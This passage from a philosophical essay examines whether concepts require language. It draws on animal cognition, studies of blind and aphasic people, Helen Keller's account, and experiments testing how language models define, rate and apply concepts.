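This works for any stimuli, because the signal in the second step carries no information about what the stimulus was. The network therefore transfers its rule to gratings without comparing two gratings or storing anything that stands for sameness. Nobody has shown that bees' brains solve the problem this way. Giurfa welcomes the model as a sign that a very small circuit can support a concept. But it is at least as natural to conclude that the task doesn't require the concept SAME, since a bee could succeed with a signal that means only "not seen lately". To credit the bee with the concept, we would want to see it use sameness in some further way, such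 as inferring that what it has learned about one flower applies to another that matches it.

Luebbert and Pachter (2024), in *The miscalibration of the honeybee odometer*, reported duplicated graphs and inconsistent numbers in a series of papers on honeybees, most of them by two of the 2001 experiment's authors. They do not list the 2001 experiment itself, but they include a 2005 follow-up on how long bees remember the sample. They recalculated one measure of how well a curve fitted the follow-up's data as 0.918, instead of the published 0.999. The bee researchers reject the criticisms and say that their critics misread the data.

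It matters, then, whether other teams find similar abilities. In a 2015 experiment that Giurfa describes, honeybees saw three discs at once, two of them identical. The bees learned to choose the odd one, or one of the pair, and applied the rule to new discs, although they may have done so by telling one from two. Results from bumblebees are mixed. In *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees* (2016), ten bees learned a matching task. Eight of them had a single trial each with new objects, and only two chose correctly, but eight trials are too few to show much either way. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022) found that untrained bees tended to follow relations more than matching objects. Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited*, found the opposite when the objects were far apart. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*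 (2025) then replicated the earlier finding that bees attend to relations and extended it to other spatial arrangements.

### Birds that hide food

Bees and pigeons responded to something in front of them or seen seconds before, but western scrub-jays hide food and come back for it days later. In experiments first published in 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer worms, but worms rot. Birds that had learned that worms rot searched for worms four hours after hiding them and for peanuts after 124 hours. Birds that had only recovered fresh worms still searched for worms after 124 hours. Before the tests, the experimenters removed the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not have smelled it.

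Jays also steal one another's food. Clayton and Nathan Emery found that if another bird had watched them hide food, jays that had been thieves moved it to new places later, when they were alone. In an experiment they ran with Joanna Dally, jays hid food in one tray while one bird watched and in another tray while a second bird watched. When one of the watchers was present again, the jays mainly moved the food that bird had seen them hide.

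The second set of findings is more open to doubt than the first. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a computer model in which simulated birds moved their food because they were stressed, without any record of what other birds had seen. Clayton and James Thom tested the stress explanation on real jays the following year and did not find the effect it predicts. But in 2021 Piero Amodio, Clayton and others reported little evidence that a related species, the Eurasian jay, protects its food according to what a rival wants or can see, and they failed to repeat some earlier results. This dispute doesn't affect the evidence that jays remember which food is where and how long it has been there.

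### Camp's middle position

Elisabeth Camp, whose distinction between weak and strong recombination Butlin used for his medical chatbot, argues that both traditional answers are too extreme. She thinks requiring language makes conceptual thought too rare, while requiring only that a creature can recombine its representations makes it too common, because the creature might do this for each scene it faces without ever thinking of anything else. Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, quotes her description of such creatures as "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments".

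Camp therefore adds stimulus-independence, the ability to think of something that isn't present. On her view, a creature has concepts if it can recombine its representations to form many of the thoughts they allow, and can do so actively, when nothing around it prompts that particular thought. Language helps greatly with both, because grammar lets a speaker join almost any subject to almost any predicate, and a word can bring to mind something miles away. But Camp denies that language is the only way to gain these abilities. An animal that sees food out of reach and fetches a stick it remembers leaving elsewhere has to think of the stick and the food together, although it cannot see both.

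The scrub-jays come fairly close to meeting Camp's conditions. A jay can connect either food with any of many places and with a longer or shorter time, and it acts on the combination when the food is out of sight. The sight of the tray may still prompt the search, so moving food after a watcher has left is better evidence of stimulus-independence. The known combinations all concern food, places, times and other birds. We have no reason to think that a jay that treats old worms as rotten could wonder whether a rival is old. Camp can accept this limit, since she requires many of the possible recombinations, not all, but it makes concept possession a matter of degree.

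### Quilty-Dunn's objections and the infant studies

Quilty-Dunn thinks Camp has mistaken good evidence of having concepts for what it is to have them. He takes concepts to be symbols in the mind, which are supposed to explain why a thinker can recombine ideas and draw inferences. If having a symbol just consisted in having those abilities, the explanation would be circular.

Quilty-Dunn also argues from limits on memory. Suppose someone has the complex concept HORSE SMALLER THAN THE LARGEST CLYDESDALE, but their memory gives out whenever they try to use it in a longer thought. They have the concept but can't recombine it because their memory is too limited. Camp already allows that an injury or a strange chemical reaction might block a concept's use without removing it. Quilty-Dunn asks why the block must be abnormal. A species could recognize things by sight but have too little memory to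 keep them in mind once they are gone. He argues that if a memory chip would let its members think about absent things, they already have the concepts without it.

He argues that because people sometimes fail to retrieve an answer they know, a thinker might store a symbol that it can never retrieve. He concludes that having a concept is just storing the right sort of symbol, even if the thinker cannot use it to think.

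The memory chip is a good objection to a simple form of stimulus-independence, but a further test is still needed. A chip might release an existing ability or help create a new one. More memory might keep the frog's fly-detecting state active after the fly had left, but that state would still have no parts to recombine. Quilty-Dunn accepts this kind of point and proposes to look at how a representation is built, in particular whether it has one part that picks out a thing and another that ascribes a property to it. The sentence "This is a fish" has such parts, "this" and "is a fish", but a picture of a fish does not.

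His evidence that creatures without language have representations with this structure comes largely from studies of infants. Psychologists hide an object, secretly change it and reveal it again, on the assumption that infants look longer when something violates their expectations. In experiments by Alan Leslie, first with Zsuzsa Kaldy and then with Melissa Kibbe, six-month-olds watched two differently shaped objects disappear behind screens, one after the other. The infants did not look longer when the first object reappeared with a different shape, but they did when it had vanished. They had apparently lost track of its shape but not of the object itself, which suggests that they represent the two separately.

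Kibbe and Leslie repeated the procedure in 2019 with a ball and a model of a human head. The infants did not notice when a striped ball turned into a spotted ball of different colours, but they did notice when a ball turned into a head or the reverse. Quilty-Dunn infers that they forgot what the object looked like but remembered its category, as if they had thought "that is a human" in a form that does not depend on words. This inference goes somewhat beyond the results. Heads look very unlike balls, and young infants pay special attention to faces, so the infants may have retained a rough impression of a face and not the concept HUMAN. Davidson would add that longer looking shows only that the infants were startled, and he thought that being startled did not require beliefs.

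Another test is whether such representations can serve as premises. If Malcolm's dog went from the empty oak straight to the maple, it might have been reasoning, but it might just as well have had two places in mind and dropped one. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* raises a similar doubt about its own first experiment. The bees chose correctly between two strips after learning only which one held no reward, but they could have been avoiding that strip.

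Mody and Carey designed a task in 2016 that separates the two explanations. An experimenter hides one sticker in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D, then shows the child that A is empty. A child who reasons "A or B, and not A" will choose B, which must hold a sticker. A child who only crosses out A has three cups left and no reason to prefer any of them. Quilty-Dunn reports that children do not reliably choose B until about the age of three. By then they are fluent enough that language could explain their success, but a grey parrot called Griffin passed the same test. Griffin had learned to use some English words, so he is not a clear case of an animal without language, although few people would say that he has one. He might also have kept track of probabilities, since seeing that A is empty makes B certain and leaves C and D at one half. However, the children who passed did as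 well as when they had seen a sticker go to a single place, which fits an all-or-nothing conclusion better than a change in estimated probabilities.

### Whether the demanding and undemanding views disagree

Quilty-Dunn finds signs of the same object representations in guppies, jumping spiders and honeybees, whereas Davidson denied that even dogs have concepts. The two sides may simply be using "concept" for different things. Davidson knew that animals discriminate, and researchers who have watched pigeons sort slides don't think the pigeons could defend their choices. Shea proposes distinguishing richer from narrower definitions of "concept", which would let both sides keep their claims.

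This would settle part of the dispute, but two disagreements would remain. Davidson inferred that dogs have no beliefs of any kind and never want anything. The experiments with jays make this hard to accept, because the birds' choices depend on what they know about the food, including where it is and how long it has been there. Hardly anyone would object to the weaker claim that dogs lack beliefs of the kind that require a grasp of truth, but that claim wouldn't show that a jay doesn't believe there are worms in the tray.

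The other disagreement is about development. Quilty-Dunn holds that the representations infants use to track objects later serve as premises in reasoning. McDowell holds that learning a language changes the nature of experience itself. Researchers can investigate this, and the result won't depend on how they define "concept". If older children's reasoning still shows the characteristic limits of infants' object memory, such as a ceiling of three or four items, that favours continuity.

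### Descriptions of red things

If jays have concepts, language is not necessary for having them. But no experiment on an animal can show whether language alone is enough, because every animal in these studies has senses and a body. Someone could therefore accept all the results above and still think either that text-only systems have concepts or that they don't.

The pigeons in the experiment sorted photographs of water rather than water itself, but most people would say that they were discriminating water indirectly. Similarly, a good language model will sort a description of a post box or a ripe tomato with the red things, though it has never sorted the things themselves. Discrimination accounts may therefore count less against systems that process only language than they first seem to.

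A photograph of a field may contain a puddle that the photographer overlooked, and a pigeon that pecked at it would be right where the photographer was wrong. A description, by contrast, normally contains only what its writer noticed and chose to mention, or what follows from that. A language model can still sometimes detect a writer's mistake. If a story has drivers stopping at a green light and setting off again at a red one, the model may suggest that the writer has mixed up the colours, because it has information about how traffic lights work. But it would have no way to correct a writer who called a green curtain red.

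Whether the model meets Glock's requirement depends on this last case. Suppose that the model sorts the curtain with the red things. If its task is to sort curtains, it has made a mistake, and it is discriminating colours indirectly, by relying on what people report. If its task is only to sort descriptions, it has made no mistake and is not discriminating colours. We can assess its answer as correct or incorrect either way, so requiring correctness doesn't determine which standard applies. A jay's hunger helps determine what counts as success for it. A model has no such need for red things, so the standard would have to come from its training or its users, as Butlin proposes, and as Coelho Mollo and Millière also do.

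Allen and Hauser's criteria are in one way easier for a language model to meet than for a pigeon. A model can conclude that something is red from countless wordings, in many languages, and use that conclusion to answer a question, write a poem or choose a paint. It can also revise what it treats as evidence. If it is told that the only lamp in a room was red, it can stop treating "the wall looked red" as a good reason to think that the wall is red. But the inputs were varied to show that an animal is keeping track of the thing behind them, and all of a model's inputs come through one channel. Varying the wording shows only that the model is not tied to one phrase.

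WATER raises an extra problem for discrimination accounts, whether the thinker is an animal or a model. Pigeons would peck just as fast at pictures of XYZ as at pictures of H2O, and a model would sort descriptions of the two liquids in the same way, so the ability to discriminate cannot explain why a thought is about one liquid and not the other. A text-only system can work with prime numbers directly, because it can try the divisors itself. If it catches its own mistake that way, it meets Allen's requirement. Bees that match three items with three are far from having the concept PRIME NUMBER. On the discrimination account, then, animals and text-only systems have almost opposite strengths.

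### Whether a prompted model is stimulus-independent

Writing only in response to messages doesn't make a chatbot stimulus-dependent, any more than writing in response to exam questions makes a student so. Camp's criterion is whether the thinker can bring in something that the situation doesn't present. When a user asks for advice about a wilting plant, for example, a chatbot may raise the possibility of blocked drainage, though the message mentions neither water nor drains. In one sense, all of a text-only system's thoughts about water, if it has any, are stimulus-independent, since it has never encountered water.

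A critic can say that the model merely reacts to the words of the prompt, which are also stimuli. This objection is most convincing when the answer is short. In a long answer, the model's own earlier words make up a growing share of the text it is continuing, and many current models write pages of working before they reply. An agent that spends hours on a program decides at each step which file to open or which test to run, so most of what it responds to is the result of its own actions.

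Camp's word "actively" adds a requirement that is harder to find in a model. A jay moves its food because it could otherwise lose it. A chatbot that is left alone does not become dissatisfied with an answer and return to the question. Developers can run a model in a loop, where it will produce new topics without further messages. That would remove the dependence on a user, but it would not by itself give the model any reason to think about one thing rather than another.

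On Quilty-Dunn's view, a model could have concepts even if it only runs when prompted. Waiting for a prompt would be a limit set by how engineers built the system, comparable to the small memory of his imagined species, and running the model in a loop would remove it as the memory chip does for the species. He would ask instead whether the model stores symbols with separate parts for things and their properties, which neither its silence between messages nor its fluency in answering them settles.

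## Studies of people who lack a sense or have lost language

Most people learn about the world through their senses and language at the same time, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. Two groups make this easier to study. People born blind depend on other people's words for nearly everything they know about colour. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to use and understand language, usually after a stroke, but can still see, hear and act.

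### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke doubted that any explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact, but might suppose that "yellow" meant the way a marigold feels. In a modern form of this view, described to the National Eye Institute (2021) by Marina Bedny, who studies blindness at Johns Hopkins University, blind people can pick up arbitrary facts about colour but lack a deeper understanding of it. Her group's results suggest nearly the opposite, that blind people understand colour in some depth but may not know some of the arbitrary facts.

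Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. The researchers asked participants for the usual colours of 54 objects, including strawberries and stop signs. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all of the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

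The researchers then described objects from an imaginary island, such as green "Enly" gems that the islanders used for power. Nobody could have heard about the colours of these objects before, but the two groups again largely agreed on which kinds would have a constant colour. They also gave similar explanations. Around a third of each group said that natural things just are the colour they are, and about as many described a process such as photosynthesis. For objects like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited visibility.

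The blind participants were weakest on the arbitrary facts that Locke thought they could learn. People who know how fruit grows and what road signs are for can work out that two stop signs should match in colour, but nothing else they know about bananas implies that bananas are yellow. Results for such facts vary. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them.

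Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, tested this kind of reasoning with 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people. The participants estimated how many colours each of a set of objects would have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, only one object had a purpose that many colours would serve. Both groups gave that object more colours, and the difference was about as large for blind as for sighted people. On average, a blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, against 0.72 for a sighted participant's. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.)

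Blind and sighted participants differed more in their reasons than in their estimates. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. The blind participant seems to have worked out the answer from what the books are for.

Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found that people blind from an early age even shared the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

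On a functional-role account, blind people have a large part of the concept RED. Someone who thinks that RED requires knowing how red looks can accept these results and reply that blind people have a different concept, as some philosophers say of Mary before she leaves her room. The experiments can't refute this, because all the questions are in words. But they do show that the concept blind people have is much richer than a handful of memorized sentences, because it supports predictions about objects nobody has described to them.

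### Animals that blind people have never seen

In an earlier study, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) investigated how people acquire such knowledge. They gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with animal names in Braille or print. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online. In the main task, participants sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The table gives the correlations between the resulting groupings.

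| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Typical blind person with sighted group | Typical sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals. The blind group's piles showed no such colour groups.

Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which was the easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles in one or two words and mostly chose the same words, while their labels for shapes were long and inconsistent.

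Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Half of the blind participants, for instance, wrongly said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 55 percent said that sharks have scales, as fish generally do. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, and most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differs most in shape from the others, 65 percent of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 percent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

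The poor results on colour have two other possible explanations. One is that blind people have felt shapes and textures, even if not an elephant's, but have no experience of colour to which they could attach a description. Kim and colleagues allow that their data don't rule this out. The other is that sighted people seldom mention the colours everyone can see. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. When speakers mentioned an animal's colour, it was the typical one only 25 percent of the time. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour they mentioned most was an unusual one, as in "white elephant".

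This weakens the argument against learning from descriptions, because a fact can be easy to describe but rarely come up in conversation. Ostarek and colleagues add that blind people must somehow have learned that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers, probably from what others told them. But there is still evidence that blind people infer an animal's features from its kind, since nobody is likely to have told half the participants that hippos are furry. More plausibly, blind people learn some general facts through language and infer many particular ones from them.

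### Visual knowledge in the statistics of words

A learner might not need to infer anything if the patterns in which words occur together already carried the information. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan tested this in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They used simple algorithms that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it, then measured, for instance, whether the vector for "shark" was closer to that for "skin" or "feathers". The distances between words matched people's judgements to a modest but real extent for shape and texture, and less well for colour.

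Kim, Elli and Bedny replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019) that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the algorithm on every dimension. The algorithm also made errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. These are good reasons to doubt that blind people learn only by tracking which words go together, but they don't show that text lacks the information about appearance, since a more capable learner might extract more from the same sentences.

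A study by van Paridon and Lupyan, *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, shows where some of the information lies. They reanalysed ratings from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, who had placed nine colour words on scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The blind participants agreed less with one another than the sighted ones did, but the average ratings of the two groups were remarkably similar. The researchers then trained word vectors on a collection of fiction and computed a score for each colour on each scale. For blue on the scale from cold to hot, the score was

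cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**),

where each word in bold stands for its vector. Subtracting one vector from the other gives a direction that runs from cold to hot, and the cosine is positive if "blue" points that way and negative if it points towards cold. These scores predicted the ratings of both groups, and did so almost as well for blind as for sighted people.

They then removed sentences from the fiction and retrained the vectors. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from one of the scales, about 1 percent of the text, made no meaningful difference. Removing sentences with words that people think of as linking a colour to a word from a scale, such as "ice" for blue and cold, made the predictions much worse. This second step removed 31 percent of the text, but the loss of text alone doesn't explain the result, because removing 80 percent by a different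 rule worsened the predictions less.

A reader could therefore come to associate blue with cold without reading a sentence that connects them, because "ice" occurs near both. This supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text contains traces of the thinking that produced it. But an association between blue and cold is much weaker than an inference, and the word vectors contain nothing like the blind participants' reasons for expecting two stop signs to match.

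### Two ways of storing the same fact

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store knowledge of colour in at least two forms, one that comes from seeing and another that does not depend on it. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Wang, Men and colleagues (2020) compared sighted people with people who were blind from birth or soon after. They report that some brain regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in the sighted, while a region in the upper front part of the left temporal lobe did so in both groups.

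*Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* points to much the same region. In blind people, this region supports knowledge of things they cannot perceive by any sense, both objects such as rainbows and abstractions such as freedom. Comparisons between blind and sighted people need some care. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the back of the brain, which normally handles vision, responds to language in people born blind, so their brains differ from sighted people's in more than the information they have received.

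The two forms of knowledge also seem to work together. In *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 33 people who had had strokes. In a scanner, the patients looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each is normally red. The researchers also measured damage to the nerve fibres connecting a language area in the temporal lobe to the visual areas that respond to colour. Patients with more damage had weaker traces of colour knowledge in the visual areas and did worse on tests of that knowledge, including one without words. All the patients could still match the word "red" to a red patch, so they hadn't simply forgotten what the word meant.

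This is a correlation in a small group of patients, but it suggests that even visual knowledge depends partly on language in people. Visual knowledge need not depend on language in other animals. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) found in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that macaques' brains represent objects' colours.

Wang's findings fit Shea's account, on which a concept is a label that gives access to several bodies of information. A sighted person's RED would give access to both forms of colour knowledge, and a blind person's to only one. Their conceptions of red would therefore differ, but they might still have the same concept. The findings count against the strong view that every part of a human concept has a sensory basis, at least if the shared region stores the knowledge rather than just helping to retrieve it.

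### Reasoning with little language left

Aphasia provides a more direct test of the claim that thought needs language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies of healthy brains and of people with brain damage. In healthy people, a network of brain areas, mostly on the left side, responds to language whether they hear it, read it or see it signed. The network responds more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to words than to nonsense words, which suggests that it processes both grammar and meaning. It hardly responds when people do arithmetic or solve unfamiliar problems, which other networks handle.

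A scan shows which brain areas a person uses for a task, but not whether the person could do it without the other areas. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore consider people with severe damage to both their vocabulary and their grammar. Many of these people can still solve mathematical problems, make plans, reason about causes, find their way around and judge how objects and events are related. Some can work out what another person believes. In an example from The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia recognize that if 123 leads to 321, then 456 should lead to 654. MIT's *Separating logic and language* adds that people with aphasia may still play chess, solve sudoku or manage the family's finances.

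Some of these tasks use symbols such as numerals, but Fedorenko and colleagues argue that a symbol need not be linguistic. Arithmetic produces no response in the brain's language areas, and people with severe aphasia can still do it. Someone who could no longer understand the sentence "91 is divisible by 7" might still be able to divide 91 by 7. These findings are compatible with Dummett's view that a thinker needs some notation for PRIME NUMBER, but they show that people can still use a notation after losing ordinary language.

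Not everyone accepts their conclusion. The New York Times reports that the linguist Noam Chomsky and others reject the idea that language is for communication. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull (2024) argues that language, like art, is not "for" anything, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them. He thinks that when people do use language to communicate, it is mainly with themselves. He argues from aesthetics and Chomsky's theory of grammar, which do little to explain how people who have lost so much language can still do algebra.

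A defender of the view that concepts require language might say that these patients have lost only the language they share with others and still have an inner system for building thoughts. That position is coherent, but it no longer supports Davidson or Brandom, who tie concepts to interpreting other speakers and to answering for what one says. An inner system would not require either. It is closer to Fodor's language of thought, which animals could also have.

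### The reply that these people once had language

The patients had all learned to speak before they became ill, so language might still be necessary for acquiring concepts, even if it is not necessary for keeping them. Fedorenko and colleagues find no clear evidence that any form of thinking in a mature brain requires language, but they call the evidence about language's role in development complex and controversial.

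The reply suits some language-based accounts better than others. McDowell holds that learning a language changes how a person experiences the world, and losing language to a stroke at 60 need not undo that change. Davidson can say that the patients gained the concept of belief by interpreting others and have kept it. But he would then have to limit his claim that creatures without language cannot have thoughts to creatures that have never had language. He also cannot appeal to a present ability to speak, as he could for someone who merely stays silent, because people with severe aphasia have largely lost that ability.

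Davidson can appeal to a person's history here, because he already thought that a speaker's history helps determine what her words mean. But doing so weakens his case, because it separates having the concept of belief from interpreting speech. If people can keep using the concept without interpreting anyone's sentences, we need a reason to think that they could only have acquired it by interpreting sentences.

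Brandom's position is harder to test. A person with aphasia can still nod, shake her head, point and object, and her family will treat her as someone with commitments. She may still take part in a much reduced practice of giving and asking for reasons. If this is enough, Brandom can credit her with concepts, but he would then need to explain why an animal that joins in some human activities does not also take part in that practice.

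Studying adults who have never had a language would be a better test. Some deaf people grow up without access to a sign language, but many of them invent gestures with their families, and those gestures may amount to a simple language. Researchers can't ethically create a clearer case by depriving children of language.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language is not sufficient for thought, which is the question that matters for text-only systems. They argue that each can occur without the other, so good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning. But a system trained on language need not resemble a human language network with the rest of the brain missing. People write down calculations, plans and arguments, and a network that learns to predict these may have to learn some of what other brain areas do in people. We can't tell whether it has done so from the division of labour in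 the human brain.

### Helen Keller

Helen Keller is often cited as someone who came to think through language. An illness left her deaf and blind at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand. About a month later, Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. In her autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller recalled suddenly understanding that everything has a name. She later described her life before Sullivan arrived as a "no-world" in which she had not known that she existed.

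Read literally, this is what Davidson would predict. But the autobiography also describes a child who asked for ice cream by miming the work of the freezer and shivering, and who once locked her mother in the pantry. These acts are hard to explain unless she wanted things and had some idea of how to get them. She also remembered that after her illness she kept making a sound for "water", a word she had learned as a baby, so the lesson at the pump may have revived a concept she already had.

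Keller wrote all this as an adult, after years of reading and conversation, about a time when she had almost no words. Nobody had tested what she could do before Sullivan came. Her story is therefore weak evidence about whether language made her able to think or gave her a way to communicate when she could already think.

Helen Keller's case gives even less support to the idea that words alone are enough to give someone concepts. She learned the word "water" while water ran over her hand, so the word was directly connected to the thing.

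Like Keller, everyone in these studies had a body and other working senses. The blind participants had never seen a banana, but they could hold, peel and eat one. When somebody told them that colour belongs to the surfaces of things, they already knew from touch what a surface is. Their knowledge of colour shows that a person can learn a great deal through language about something she cannot perceive, but not that she could have learned about surfaces, fruit and animals in the same way, all at once and with no experience of anything. A text-only system would have to do that, and no known person has done it. The human evidence doesn't test this possibility for WATER, because every participant had drunk water.

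## Experiments on how language models apply and combine concepts

A language model trained only on text has never touched a surface, peeled a banana or drunk water, and no study of people could include such a learner. Researchers can compare its use of concepts with people's to see how much it has learned from words alone. A success in these experiments is more informative than a failure, because a single text-only model that does a task shows that such a system can do it. When a model from 2023 fails, the cause may be a weakness of that model rather than a limit of learning from text. Developers have since replaced nearly every model in the studies below.

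### Finding the word for a description

The main experiment in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* tested whether base language models could supply the word that matches a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers worked mainly with LLaMA3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. Each prompt began with examples of other descriptions and their correct words. The model gave the expected word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24.

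The model could have stored many of these pairs in training, since there are dictionaries on the web, but some results make simple storage less likely. The model did about as well with different descriptions of the same concept. It did worse when the researchers scrambled the word order, so it was not just reacting to which words appeared. In another test, the prompt included an example that paired the description being tested with a wrong answer, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the false pairing and gave the right word.

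The researchers also compared people's judgements with the distances between the vectors that the model had computed by the end of each description. People had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The odd one out according to the distances matched people's choice 52.4 percent of the time, where guessing would match 33 percent of the time and people's disagreements with one another set a ceiling of about 68 percent. The vectors also predicted people's ratings of particular features, such as the speed and size of animals. Over 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. A model can't do this well by recording only which animals are alike, because cheetahs, for example, rank near the top for speed but not for size.

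The match was worst where people had relied on colour or texture. People born blind also agreed least with sighted people about colour, so the poor match may reflect a limit on what anyone can easily learn from words. It suggests that a text-only model has a thinner conception of colours, including red, than of most other things.

A model might organize concepts much as people do but make little use of that organization. The researchers note that models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they write ordinary text. Models whose vectors were structured more like LLaMA3-70B's tended to score higher on tests of language and reasoning, but larger size and more training could explain both the similarity and the higher scores, without one causing the other.

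### Ratings of what people see, hear and do

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the kinds of features on which models and people differ. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered features not tied to a particular sense or action, such as how exciting or concrete a thing is. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five asked how much they experience it through actions of a given part of the body. The GPT ratings date from mid-2023 and are now out of date.

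The table shows on how many scales the researchers found no evidence that a model agreed less with individual people than those people agreed with one another.

| Model | Training data | Other features (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Actions (5 scales) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

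The two text-only models fell short of the human level on every scale for senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

The scales measure what models know about human experience. When the researchers asked the model how much it experienced things through the senses, it replied that it had no body, so they asked instead how much human beings experience them. Someone who has never had a sense of smell can learn that people enjoy roses largely for their scent, and a model could learn this too, so high ratings would not show that it had experienced anything. Low ratings show that a model lacks some information about roses, but many philosophers would say that a thinker can have the concept ROSE with a poor conception of roses.

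Training on images seems to have narrowed the gap, although the evidence is indirect. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images, and Gemini still fell short on all six senses. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their conclusion that models do poorly on sensory features, but it also suggests that better training on text can produce some of the gains they credit to images.

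### Correct definitions and wrong applications

OpenAI's GPT-4o could clearly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to write in the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognize that they didn't. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

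They start from the reason why short exams work for people. A person who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and will also write bad haikus, all with the same mistake. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that gives 1 to every string it counts as a correct use and 0 to every other string. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

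if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in *S* right but its interpretation of the concept differs from the correct one, *f*\*. This can happen if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, in which case an exam designed for people is not a valid test of a model.

In one experiment, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had correctly defined. They were wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example of a concept, 40 percent when producing an example, and 40 percent when editing something so that it fit the concept or stopped fitting it. The published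 figure for judging examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

Whether these errors count against having a concept depends on the account of concepts. If having the concept HAIKU is partly being able to tell haikus from other poems, a model that often can't do so lacks part of what is required. On a functional-role account, the state that produces the definition should also guide the sorting and the writing. If it doesn't, it may be only a stored sentence about haikus. On a social externalist account, the errors matter less. Burge's patient applied "arthritis" to his thigh and still had the concept, so misuse alone doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, provided it is disposed to accept correction.

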